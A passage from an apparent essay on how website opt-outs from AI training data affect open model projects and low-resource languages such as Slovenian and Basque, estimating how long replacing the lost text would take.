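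Most open projects train on far less text than the web contains, so they can replace tokens lost to restrictions with others. Olmo 3, for example, used 5.93 trillion tokens. But the restricted sites may hold medical or technical knowledge that is scarce elsewhere. Open projects also publish their datasets, so anyone can check whether they kept text from sites that opted out. A company with a private archive faces no such check and may keep text that an open project feels obliged to delete.

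The longest delays are likely in languages with little text. A developer that loses some English text can wait for more compute and train a larger model. A developer working in Basque or Slovenian may already repeat its text so often that neither a larger model nor another pass would help much, so it would have to wait for people to write more.

Replacing the growth of demand with the growth of text in the formula for the exhaustion date gives an estimate of that wait. Villalobos and colleagues assume that the web's text grows by 0–10% a year. *Apertus*'s developers removed about 4% of their non-English text because of opt-outs. At 5% growth a year, replacing that share of a language's text would take ten months. Replacing 7.2% would take a year and a half, while the same loss delays a frontier developer by about nine days.

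These waits are upper estimates, because a model can transfer much of what it learns from English, and developers can translate text. Translation can supply a chemistry lesson in Slovenian, but not a Slovenian court ruling or local election report that appeared only on a closed site. Small languages are also more exposed to a single company's decisions, such as Shoptet's change of default for Czech shops. A frontier model could therefore reach a coding milestone on schedule and still have less information about events in Slovenia than it would if local publishers had kept their sites open.
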